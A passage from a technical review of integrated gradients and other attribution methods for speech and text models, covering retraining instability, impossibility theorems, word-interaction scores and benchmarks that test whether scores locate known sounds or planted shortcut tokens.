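Speech models with nearly the same test score can behave differently on other data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned six copies of a speech language model, Granite-Speech-2B, on 460 hours of audiobooks. The copies started from identical weights, but each used a different random seed. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on other audiobook recordings, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, where the best copy on audiobooks did worst. This is usually called underspecification,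 meaning that the training data leave open how a model should treat inputs unlike those it has learned from.

The spread usually shrank when Ginjala and colleagues trained on 960 hours of more varied speech, but it did not disappear. Their experiment measured transcription errors, so it does not show which parts of a recording the copies used. It does show that near-identical accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence that models work the same way.

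The gender task in Shen and colleagues' study seems especially open to different solutions. It uses 301 recordings from each of the 40 speakers, and the training and test data appear to be split by recording rather than by speaker. A copy could score close to 100% either by learning general features of masculine and feminine voices or by recognising the 40 individuals, perhaps even by their microphones.

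For action and object, however, most of IG's disagreement probably does not come from copies relying on different words. If one copy relied on "bedroom" and another on "heat", silencing each word in turn should also have produced different rankings. But silencing whole words gave much higher agreement on the same copies and commands.

The path is another possible source of disagreement. All nine copies share the same straight line from the embeddings of silence to those of a recording, but they were never trained on the inputs in between. Two copies can respond alike to every real command and still have very different gradients halfway along this line. With exact integration, a difference in IG scores always reflects some real difference between two copies, but that difference may never affect how they respond to speech.

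LIME's low agreement is harder to interpret because the method uses random samples. SHAP does too, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separated the effect of sampling from that of retraining. They varied the training seed while holding the explanation settings fixed, then kept one trained model and varied the samples. On tabular financial, medical and census data, retraining generally caused more disagreement for small datasets and sampling caused more for large ones. In one credit decision, two runs of SHAP on the same model shared none of their top three features. Sampling could also account for part of LIME's low agreement, whereas IG with a fixed silent baseline uses no random samples.

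### A theorem about correlated features

The example with two equal frames is a simple case of a general result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. They use these words in a narrow sense:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts *j* above *k* whenever the model's attribution for *j* is higher.
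- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every trained copy of the model.
- A ranking is complete if it decides the order of every pair, without ties.

"Faithful" here means only agreement with the attribution scores, which may misrepresent the model. "Complete" is unrelated to IG's completeness property.

To prove this, suppose that one copy scores *j* above *k* and another scores *k* above *j*. A complete ranking has to put either *j* or *k* first, say *j*. A stable ranking keeps this order for both copies, so it contradicts the second copy's scores.

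The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that such a pair of copies exists. Caraker and colleagues derive this premise from symmetry. They require that swapping the two features leaves the expected error unchanged, and that if training can produce a model, it can also produce the same model with the two features swapped. Training must also involve chance and have no built-in preference for either feature. Under these conditions, retraining will sometimes favour one feature and sometimes the other.

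Experiments with medical data by Caraker and colleagues show that the stability of a ranking depends on how close two measurements are in importance, as well as on their correlation. Two measures of tumour cell size had a correlation of 0.98 and were about equally useful, and their order differed between retrained models 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order changed only 2% of the time. Small neural networks were less stable than decision trees: across 20 retrained networks, 380 of 435 pairs of measurements had a disagreement rate above 10%. Only 47 pairs did when the researchers kept one network and just repeated SHAP's sampling.

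Neighbouring audio frames meet only some of these conditions. They are strongly correlated, and two frames in the middle of a steady vowel are about equally useful. But the theorem is about ranking features by their importance over a whole dataset, and a frame number has no fixed meaning across recordings. Frame 46 may fall in "bedroom" in one recording and in "heat" in the next. Caraker and colleagues argue that scores for single inputs are on average at least as unstable as the overall ones, but their argument depends on each feature keeping the same meaning across inputs.

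The symmetry condition is also doubtful for speech. Caraker and colleagues point out that a neural network can exchange two features by exchanging its input neurons. But wav2vec 2.0 uses convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position and depend on the order of the frames, so it cannot simply swap frames 46 and 47 in every recording. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that retrained speech models must disagree about neighbouring frames. If two copies do disagree on a recording, though, the theorem applies, and no single ranking without ties can match both.

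For speech, this is a reason not to read meaning into the order of frames within a vowel. Scores for the whole vowel or word should be more stable, as the sums in the example with *a* and *b* were. Redundancy between neighbouring frames therefore cannot explain the disagreement that remained between words after pooling in Shen and colleagues' study. Some of it might arise because certain words tend to occur together. In a preliminary test on text, Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a small language model and ranked words by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent pairs, including "not" and "bad". Attention is a different measure from IG, and they present this result as suggestive only.

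They recommend averaging the scores of many retrained models and reporting ties where the order remains unclear. With 25 models, this reduced disagreement to below 1% in artificial data, but only from 45% to 30% for the two measures of cell size. The average also describes what a training procedure tends to produce, whereas someone investigating a particular voice assistant needs the scores of the copy in use, even if the next copy would have different ones. For that person, low ISA is a reason not to generalise from one copy to others, but it doesn't settle whether the scores are right for the copy in use.

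### Do different methods choose the same words?

Another way to repeat the measurement is to keep the model and change the method. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) compares IG with Partition SHAP, a Shapley method that measures how the output changes when groups of tokens are missing. Both were applied to a text model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. The model's average accuracy over five seeds was 83% on 48 test transcripts.

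IG and SHAP highlighted the same kinds of words, namely words describing the picture, such as "reach" and "cookies", and conversational words such as "well". They agreed much less about individual words. Of the 20 tokens with the most positive or most negative IG scores, only 11 had the same sign under both methods, about as many as expected by chance. The rank correlation was 0.362. "Reach" counted towards dementia under both methods, while "cookies" counted towards it under IG and against it under SHAP.

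Some of this disagreement may come from retraining rather than from the methods. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde averaged IG over five seeds but ran SHAP on only one. For "cookies", the average IG score was 0.113 with a standard deviation of 0.191 across seeds, so even the sign is uncertain under IG alone. The score for "well" varied much less, with an average of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.030. The model had only 213 training transcripts, and small datasets tend to make explanations less stable, according to research reviewed in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026).

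Even on a single model, the two methods could both be correct and still disagree, because they define a contribution differently, as the earlier example of min(*a*, *b*) showed. Agreement would also be weak evidence that they are correct, since two methods can share a bias, for instance if both use silence to stand for missing speech. Shen and colleagues note that earlier studies used agreement between methods as a substitute for validity, and call for a more direct comparison with the model itself.

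## Does a high score logically imply that the model depends on the word?

Suppose "bedroom" gets the highest score for the location in "Turn up the bedroom heat". The scores pass the completeness check, and every retrained copy of the model gives the same ranking. A reader will probably conclude that the model depends on "bedroom", but that could mean any of these claims:

| Claim | How to test it |
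|---|---|
| Necessity: without "bedroom", the model would not predict *bedroom*. | Remove the word and keep the rest. |
| Sufficiency: "bedroom" is enough for the prediction, whatever the other words are. | Keep the word and change the rest. |
| Local sensitivity: a slightly different "bedroom" would change the output. | Alter the sound of the word a little. |
| Representation: the model treats this stretch of sound as the word "bedroom". | Examine the network's internal vectors. |

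IG tests none of these directly. It measures how much of the change in output from silence to the recording comes through the samples of "bedroom" while all the other samples change too.

A feature can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reviews methods that search for necessary features, which change the prediction when altered, or for sufficient features, which make all the others irrelevant. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) call a feature a "but-for cause" if changing it alone changes the prediction. Because few features of a realistic model are strictly sufficient, these researchers measure sufficiency as the share of situations in which the prediction holds while the feature stays fixed.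 For "bedroom", a researcher could splice the word into many other commands and count how often the model still predicts *bedroom*.

They also tested whether high-scoring features have these properties. On two datasets about income and credit, they found more ways to reverse a prediction by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. They used LIME and SHAP scores on tabular data, so the result may not hold for IG on speech. But it shows that a feature can rank at the top without being necessary, even in ordinary trained models.

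IG scores cannot show that a model represents words internally. IG is implementation invariant, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if only one of them has an internal word detector.

Sarpong and Commey collect stronger interpretations of attribution scores from published applied work, such as that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the output by the amount of its score, or that a high-scoring feature matters more for the real-world phenomenon. They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of these without strong extra assumptions.

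The last reading fails even when the model uses the feature. Suppose a microphone's hum adds 0.5 to a measurement of a vowel whose true value is 1, and a nearby pause contains only the hum. A sensible model subtracts the pause from the vowel, which gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of zero, IG gives the vowel a score of 1.5 and the pause a score of −0.5, although the hum is unrelated to what the speaker wants. Statisticians call a feature like the pause a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists IG among many methods that give non-zero scores to suppressors.

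### Either word, or both?

Let *a* and *b* stand for the presence of two words, where 1 means the full word, 0 means silence, and values in between mean a partial signal. The recording is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). If either word is enough for the prediction, a simple model is *F* = *a* + *b* − *ab*. If the model needs both words, *F* = *ab*. A third model adds half a point for each word:

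| Model | IG score of each word | Output falls by, if one word is removed | Output with one word alone | Gradient for each word at the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word: *a* + *b* − *ab* | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both words: *ab* | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half a point each: (*a* + *b*)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the either-word model, the gradient for *a* is 1 − *b*. On the line from silence to the recording, both inputs equal α, so the score of *a* is the integral of 1 − α from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. In the both-words model, the gradient for *a* is *b*, so its score is the integral of α, which is also 1/2. The scores are identical even though each word is sufficient but unnecessary in the either-word model, and necessary but insufficient in the both-words model.

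In the voice assistant's invented training set, every heating request concerns the bedroom. Suppose the two words are "bedroom" and "heat". Given "Turn up the kitchen heat", the either-word model wrongly warms the bedroom because the command contains "heat", while the both-words model doesn't because "bedroom" is missing. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", both models give the right answer with the same word scores, so comparing the scores can't reveal which model is faulty. Silencing "bedroom" in that recording would reveal it, because the output would stay at 1 in the faulty model and drop to 0 in the other.

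A different attribution method would not necessarily distinguish the three models. The two words play identical roles in each model, so any method that gives one score per word and satisfies symmetry must score them equally. If the method also satisfies completeness, the scores must sum to 1, so each word gets 1/2 in all three models. The Shapley value satisfies both conditions and therefore gives the same scores as IG.

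IG's score of 1/2 for each word is still defensible for the either-word model. Neither word is a but-for cause, because the other is enough to produce the prediction, but it would be odd to conclude that neither contributed. Mothilal and colleagues use a weaker notion, the "actual cause", for a feature that would decide the prediction under some setting of the other features. Both words qualify, since each is decisive when the other is absent. A removal test that silences one word at a time would give both words 0 and miss the redundancy, so IG's score does not predict the result of that test.

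The gradients computed along the line contain part of the missing information. The either-word model's gradient falls from 1 to 0, while the both-words model's gradient rises from 0 to 1. Averaging discards this difference, but a researcher could plot the gradients before averaging them. However, with a zero waveform as the baseline for wav2vec2-base, the curve's shape would mostly reflect how the first normalisation responds to volume.

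### Scores for pairs of words

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend the Shapley value so that pairs of features get scores of their own. With only two words, the score for the pair is

*F*(both) − *F*(*a* alone) − *F*(*b* alone) + *F*(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the either-word model and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the both-words model. A negative value means the words duplicate each other, and a positive value means they work together. Each word also gets a separate score, equal to the output with that word alone minus the output with neither. These scores are 1 and 1 for the either-word model and 0 and 0 for the both-words model, so each model's three scores still add up to 1.

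The exact method needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. That takes only 32 runs for a five-word command, but it is infeasible when each of 36,000 audio samples is a feature. For longer inputs, Dhamdhere and colleagues compute interactions only among the features with high IG or Shapley scores. This shortcut can miss interactions involving a word that matters but has a score near zero.

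Changing the baseline is another way to tell the models apart. Sarpong and Commey show that for the product *ab*, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from 1/2 and 1/2 to 0 and 1. The new baseline already contains *a*, so the scores measure only the effect of adding *b*. For the either-word model, the same baseline gives 0 and 0 because the output is already 1 without *b*.

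In speech, this baseline is the original recording with one word silenced. Only that word's samples differ, so by completeness their scores add up exactly to the change in output from silencing it. IG then correctly shows whether the word is necessary, but comparing the model's outputs with and without the word gives the same total. The integration is useful here only for dividing that total among the word's samples.

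### Zero for the word that matters

The either-word example might suggest that IG at least spreads credit among words that could matter. It need not do even that. Consider

*F*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + 6*a*(1 − *a*)*b*

When each word is either fully present or fully absent, either *a* or 1 − *a* is zero, so the second term vanishes and the output equals *a*. Removing *a* therefore lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing *b* changes nothing. Yet IG scores *b* at 1, the integral of 6α(1 − α) from 0 to 1, and *a* at 0, so it gives all the credit to a word whose removal has no effect.

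No axiom fails here. The output does depend on *b* when *a* is partly present, so sensitivity (b) allows *b* a score. The extra term rises and falls again along the path, and IG counts its effects whether or not partly present words occur in real speech. This function is contrived, but milder versions of the problem can arise without a contrived function. With *F* = *a*⁹*b*, the model needs both words just as it does with *ab*, but *a* gets 0.9 and *b* gets only 0.1. The low score could lead a reader to dismiss *b* as unimportant, even though the output is 0 without it.

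Sensitivity (b) guarantees that a word the model ignores scores zero, but a word the model depends on can also score zero. This happens when positive and negative gradients cancel, or when the input matches its baseline.

### The impossibility theorems

In these examples the words interact. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about small changes to the input that needs no interaction at all. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP:

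- A method is complete if its scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. With a single baseline, this is the completeness property of IG.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions with one feature each, every feature's score depends only on its own function.

For such a sum, *F*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ), the two conditions leave no freedom. With a single baseline, the score of feature *j* must be

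*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *f*ⱼ(*x′*ⱼ)

The score depends only on the function's values at the input and at the baseline, so the function's behavior near the input doesn't affect it.

A score of 0 doesn't show whether a small increase in a feature would raise the model's output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a feature has a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The function *f*(*x*) = |2*x* − 1| − 1 is 0 at both points, so the feature's score is 0, yet raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.2. The score is also 0 for −*f*, but the same change lowers the output by 0.2. For a model that ignores the feature, the score is again 0 and the change has no effect.

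The same holds for any score, not just zero. A function can have any slope near the input and any value at the input, provided that it can bend somewhere between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, every score is compatible with every behaviour near the input. The first is that the question concerns a neighbourhood of the input small enough to leave some of the baseline outside. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to join any behaviour inside the neighbourhood to suitable values outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, since a ReLU network can add bends almost anywhere.

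Pooling scores into words does not avoid the problem. An appendix extends the result to groups of features, and a spoken word is a group of several thousand audio samples.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues treat using an attribution as a hypothesis test. Someone has a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether making "bedroom" slightly less distinct would lower the output, and answers it by applying a rule to the scores, perhaps "yes if the score is above 0.1".

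The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "yes" across all models where the true answer is yes. (This is unrelated to the sensitivity axioms.) Its specificity is defined the same way for "no". Ignoring the scores and answering "yes" with probability *p* gives a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*, which add up to 1.

The theorem is that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can bring the sum above 1. This is because any given set of scores can come from a model where the answer is yes and from another where it is no. If the rule outputs "yes" for these scores with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* for the first model and 1 − *q* for the second. Its worst-case probabilities can be no higher than these. The rule "yes if the score is above 0.1" does much worse than a coin flip by this measure. Some model has a score below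 0.1 although the answer is yes, and another has a score above 0.1 although the answer is no, so the rule's worst-case probabilities are both 0.

This result is about what can be guaranteed about IG scores, so it does not mean that the scores are random or that half of all conclusions from them are wrong. But in another proposition, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a setting where the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

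The theorem also doesn't cover removing a word entirely. When the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, IG gives feature *j* the score *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *f*ⱼ(*x′*ⱼ), which is exactly how much the output drops when that feature is set to its baseline value. IG can therefore be wrong about removal only when features interact, as in the either-word model, though it can be wrong about small changes even without interactions.

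Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for very small changes, the plain gradient passes the test that IG fails. In the earlier ReLU example, the gradient is 0 because a slight change to the input does not affect the output, while the IG score is 1 because returning to the baseline would lower the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues count the zero gradient as a failure because they want to explain the difference from the baseline, but it is the right answer to a question about slight changes, where the IG score is misleading.

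### Do ordinary networks behave this badly?

A theorem about the worst model in a large class does not establish what happens with trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They tested 20 examples and used 40 different thresholds to turn the scores into answers to yes-or-no questions from two common uses of attribution. One was algorithmic recourse, which means deciding which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. The other was finding spurious features, which a model should not be using. IG and SHAP often performed close to random guessing.

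Nobody built these networks to mislead the method, so the results make it harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived functions. They are limited as evidence about speech, however, because none of the datasets contained audio. The researchers computed IG with two baselines but only 20 steps, the low end of the range in the original paper, so numerical error may have worsened some of the scores. The questions also concerned changes to features near their actual values, whereas people who look at word scores more often want to know what would happen without the word.

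The theorem is also less limiting when something is known about the model. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives the feature's coefficient, which determines the effect of any small change to that feature. A trained speech network lies somewhere between a linear model and an arbitrary function. If the output rises steadily as "bedroom" goes from silence to full strength, and the other words hardly affect this rise, the word's score will predict the effect of both silencing and weakening it. But the scores alone cannot show that the network behaves this way, so a researcher has to check by running it on other inputs.

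Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should state exactly what they want to know, then test it directly by running the model many times on inputs chosen for that purpose. They prove a bound on how many runs are enough, and one of their examples needs roughly 20,000. IG takes 50 gradient computations with Captum's default settings, so direct testing can require far more computation when a question covers a large set of possible changes.

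For a spoken command, many questions take much less computation to answer. Once a researcher has chosen a replacement for "bedroom", checking whether the prediction stays the same takes one more run of the model. Testing all 31 ways of removing one or more of the five words takes 31 runs, fewer than the gradient computations for a single set of IG scores. These tests would show that "heat" is redundant and identify any pair of words that the model needs together.

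## Does integrated gradients find the right place when the answer is known?

We can work out by hand what each word does in a function as simple as *ab* or *a* + *b* − *ab*, but not in a trained speech network. Researchers therefore build test cases where they know in advance which part of the recording should matter. They can take recordings labeled with the exact time of each sound and check whether the scores for "dog" are highest during the barking. They can also plant an artificial cue in the training data, confirm that the model has learned to rely on it, and check whether the cue gets the highest score.

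### A sound's location may not be the evidence

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) state that their time-based test assumes that the useful information lies only inside the labelled event and that every part of the event matters. They think the first assumption is reasonable for their tasks and the second is probably false. In their recordings of drum hits, most of the energy comes at the start of each hit, but the label covers the whole fading sound. When they counted only the first quarter of a second of each label as correct, the result for their best explanation method went from good to nearly perfect, although the scores the method gave the audio had not changed.

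With partly faked speech, even the first half of the assumption can fail. A forger replaces a few words of a genuine recording with synthetic speech, and a detector has to identify the recording as partly fake. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting fake audio, used Grad-CAM to see where one detector's attribution fell. The average score was 60% above the overall average at the joins between real and fake audio, but 12% below it in the fake speech itself. An earlier study, *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* (2024), had found the same emphasis on joins. If the detector does rely on clumsy joins, a faithful method should produce this pattern, but a test that treats the fake words as the right answer would count it as an error.

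Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, tested four attribution methods on a detector built on wav2vec 2.0, using partly faked speech in which the fake regions were known. Three of the methods gave fake regions higher average scores than genuine ones. The exception was GradientSHAP, a close relative of IG that averages gradients at random points between the baseline, here silence, and the recording. The difference was small, with about 40% of GradientSHAP's attribution falling on fake regions, against 42% to 45% for the other methods. On other recordings, replacing the audio GradientSHAP scored highest with noise caused more detection errors than replacing the audio chosen by any other method. From the location test alone, we can't tell whether GradientSHAP failed on the partly faked speech or the detector used something in the genuine parts.

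### Household sounds with exact times

In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) tested how well IG locates sounds in time. They mixed 10-second recordings from separate sounds, so they knew exactly when each sound began and ended. Each recording contained one to three events from ten classes, such as dog, dishes, running water and speech, over quiet background noise.

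Dumpis and Virtanen trained a classifier to detect which sounds occur in a recording, without giving it the times of those sounds. They reused a large network that other researchers had pretrained on AudioSet, a collection of labelled sound clips, and trained only a new final layer, on 823 recordings. They then ran IG on the waveforms of 97 test recordings, once for each class the model detected, with a silent baseline and 50 steps. They took the absolute values of the scores, averaged them over each tenth of a second, and marked every frame above a threshold.

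Their main measure is intersection over union (IoU), the time shared by the marked frames and the event divided by the total time covered by either. If an event lasts from second 2 to second 4 and the marked frames run from second 3 to second 5, they share one second out of three, so the IoU is 0.33. A second measure, the pointing game, uses no threshold and records only whether the highest-scoring frame lies inside the event.

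| Source of the scores | IoU | Highest frame inside the event |
|---|---|---|
| IG on the classifier | 0.39 | 82.6% |
| Frame-by-frame model, trained without times | 0.42 | 97.3% |
| Frame-by-frame model, trained with times | 0.45 | 97.9% |
| Random scores | 0.19 | 28.3% |
| Loudness of the recording | 0.16 | 15.9% |

IG did far better than chance, so its scores carry information about when a sound occurs. The scores also reflect more than volume, even though a silent baseline favours loud passages.

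In about one case in six, however, the highest-scoring frame lay outside the event. Taking absolute values may be partly responsible. If a vacuum cleaner lowers the probability of *blender*, its frames get large negative scores, which look like evidence for a blender once the sign is removed. Numerical error can't be ruled out either, because Dumpis and Virtanen do not report the completeness gap.

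Speech is the most relevant class here. The classifier recognised it better than any other class, detecting 98% of speech events, but IG's IoU for speech was only 0.32. Only dishes scored lower under IG, at 0.20. The frame-by-frame models reached 0.41 and 0.43 for speech.

### How the threshold and max pooling lower the overlap

Dumpis and Virtanen tried every threshold from the 1st to the 99th percentile. IG did best at the 56th, which marks the top 44% of frames, or 4.4 seconds of every recording. At this threshold, a one-second event can have an IoU of at most 1/4.4, or 0.23, even if all its frames rank at the top, while a four-second event can reach 0.91. With random scores, the highest-scoring frame fell inside the event 28% of the time, so events fill roughly 28% of a recording on average. A perfect ranking would therefore have an average IoU of about 0.64.

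The IoU therefore depends heavily on how long a sound lasts. This helps explain why steady sounds such as an electric shaver (0.67) scored well and clattering dishes scored badly under all three models. A spoken word of 0.3 seconds could score at most 0.07 at this threshold, so the figures don't apply to words.

A stricter threshold, marking only the top 20% of frames, lowered IG's IoU to 0.34 on average. At their own thresholds, the frame-by-frame models reached 0.54 when trained without event times and 0.65 when trained with them, so the headline comparison with 0.42 and 0.45 makes IG look closer to these models than it is. The size of the true gap is uncertain because the better model's 0.65 doesn't fit its reported threshold. That threshold, the 28th percentile, should mark 72% of the recording. When events fill 28% of a recording, marking 72% of it gives an average IoU of at most about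 0.39, so the percentiles for these models must work differently from the description.

The comparison also depends on how the scores are averaged. When all ten classes are weighted equally, IG scores 0.46 and the frame-by-frame models score 0.47 and 0.49. But the classifier detected only 15% of blender events and 17% of frying events, so IG's scores for those classes come from very few recordings.

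The classifier's design also keeps the overlap low. It computes 2,048 features at each moment and then applies max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature over the whole recording. If a feature takes the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at five moments, only the 0.9 reaches the final layer. Slightly changing any of the other four values doesn't affect the output, so the gradient for those values is zero.

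If a few striking syllables supply most of the highest values, the classifier relies on those and ignores the rest of the sentence. Dumpis and Virtanen suggest that this may be why IG picks out peaks instead of whole events. Correct scores would then cover only a small part of a long stretch of speech and get a low IoU. The frame-by-frame models are separate networks, so their scores cannot show whether the first classifier relied on only a few syllables.

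This objection applies less to the pointing game. If the classifier relies on the event at all, the highest score should lie inside the event, even if the classifier uses only a few moments. The 82.6% is therefore more informative about IG's errors than the 0.39.

### Finding words from gradients

The largest test of how well gradients locate words uses plain gradients. Zeyer and colleagues compute the gradient of each transcribed token's log-probability with respect to each input frame, and use the gradient's length as the frame's score for that token. A search then finds the best way to align the tokens with the recording in order, allowing silence only between words. This gives a start and end time for every word without extra training.

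They tried it on sixteen speech recognisers and compared the result with each model's usual source of word times, such as its attention weights. The table gives the share of word boundaries within 50 milliseconds of the true time, for read sentences (TIMIT) and interviews (Buckeye):

| Model | TIMIT, gradients | TIMIT, usual source | Buckeye, gradients | Buckeye, usual source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
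| Whisper-large-v3, gradients at the input | 57.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Whisper-large-v3, gradients three-quarters through the encoder | 76.9% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 69.1% |
| MMS-FA, a wav2vec 2.0 model for alignment | 64.3% | 71.5% | 58.2% | 69.9% |
| Voxtral, a speech language model | 45.6% | 61.1% | 51.0% | 65.5% |
| FastConformer-CTC, a streaming model | 32.0% | 1.1% | 30.1% | 2.2% |

The Montreal Forced Aligner placed 92.3% and 90.0% of boundaries within the same margin, so gradients are a mediocre aligner. But they work to some degree on every model, including speech language models that have no built-in word times. For MMS-FA, the Buckeye figure was 58.2% with gradients taken at wav2vec 2.0's convolutional features and 47.7% with gradients taken at the waveform. This favours scoring the convolutional features over scoring individual samples.

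These results are weaker support for IG than they may seem. Zeyer and colleagues also tried IG and found that it did not beat a single gradient, though they give no figures. The search also contributes a good deal by forcing the words into the right order, and the researchers gave quiet frames less weight because the gradients were active even in silence. Word scores from IG get neither correction. Without the weighting, the error for Whisper-large-v3 on Buckeye rose from 53 to 70 milliseconds in one comparison.

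More importantly, the evidence for a transcribed word is mostly the sound of that word. When a recogniser writes "bedroom", someone has usually just said "bedroom", so it is almost certain in advance where the attribution should fall. But a classifier that outputs the location *bedroom* could have relied on the word "heat". A method that finds the right words for a recogniser has not been shown to reveal when a classifier relies on the wrong ones.

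The keyword test by Bolaños and colleagues has the same limit. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 model to detect the word "little" in audiobook recordings and explained it with several perturbation methods. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random segment inside the word scores higher than a random segment outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and every method came close to 1. The detector had an accuracy of 82%, and the test used only 50 recordings that it got right. Nothing else in a sentence reliably signals "little", so almost all the evidence had to be in the word itself.

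### Testing single speech sounds

An earlier test went below the word. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used TIMIT, where linguists marked the start and end of every phoneme, meaning each distinct speech sound. They explained a phoneme recogniser with LIME, which silences random segments. For 630 speakers reading the same sentence, they counted how often the phoneme's own segment ranked at the top:

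| Method | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| LIME on the linguists' segments | 40% | 62% |
| The same, silencing only nearby segments | 49% | 76% |
| Silencing nearby segments of 70 milliseconds each | 86% | 96% |

Better explanations account for little of the jump in the last row, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Nearly 40% of the phonemes overlap with more than one of the 70-millisecond segments, and the researchers counted a hit if any of these segments ranked high, so a phoneme that straddles two segments has two chances of a hit. Silencing only nearby segments also builds some of the expected answer into the method, because distant audio then has less chance of getting credit.

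Later work shows that a phoneme's boundaries only roughly mark where high scores should fall. *Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) applied a perturbation method to a modern recogniser and kept the highest-scoring 3% of points in each spectrogram. For vowels, nearly every frame contained at least one of these points. For sounds such as "t" and "k", the points covered the burst of air as the mouth opens far better than the closure before it, which is often silent. Anyone who expects high scores throughout a "t" would therefore count a sensible explanation as half wrong. Neither study used IG, so they help more with designing such a test than with predicting its result.

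### Planted shortcuts in text

Planting a cue in the data avoids most of the doubt about where the evidence lies. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labelled each copy according to its inserted tokens. In the simplest version, one token means a positive review and another a negative one. In harder versions, a token counts only if a second one is present, or the label depends on the order of two tokens. The altered copies enlarged each dataset by 20%.

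Before computing any scores, they checked that the model trained with the shortcut got nearly every new text with planted tokens right, and that a model trained on the original data did no better than chance on those texts. The first model's accuracy was at least 99.7% in every case, and the second's was 50%. Together, these results show that only the planted tokens determine the first model's answers.

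They then measured precision: when the shortcut has one token, how often that token ranks first, and when it has two, what share of the top two places they take. Averaging the published figures over three datasets gives:

| Model | Method | One-token shortcut | Two-token shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IG, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| BERT | IG, mask-token baseline | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| BERT | Length of a single gradient | 0.99 | 0.97 |
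| LSTM | IG, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | Length of a single gradient | 0.77 | 0.52 |

IG was excellent at finding the planted token on the LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence. With a zero baseline on BERT, which is a Transformer, it missed the token more often than it found it. The token alone settled the label, so these misses can't be explained by the model relying on something else. Each model was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

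For BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave the same results as multiplying the gradient by the input on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and the number of steps made no difference. This is probably because BERT normalises each token's vector at the start of the network, which cancels most of the change along the line, as described earlier for wav2vec 2.0 with a zero embedding. The LSTM, where integrated gradients succeeded, has no such step, and the two methods gave different results. Users of wav2vec 2.0 who start from zeros should therefore expect the same problem as with BERT.

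Despite this warning, *DBR* (2025), which proposes a way to make text models less dependent on shortcuts, identifies the shortcut words by taking the tokens with the highest IG scores. This assumes that IG ranks shortcut words highest, which it failed to do for BERT. Another follow-up, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), masked top-scoring tokens instead of planting any. It found that simple attribution methods worked well on language models trained for one task but generally less well on models trained to follow instructions.

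*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the shortcut by adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images in each class and training a separate classifier at each rate. As a classifier relies more on the block, its accuracy on images without the block falls, and the scores for the real contents of the image should fall too. This is a harder test than a shortcut that decides every label, because the scores have to reflect partial reliance.

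### Planted cues in speech

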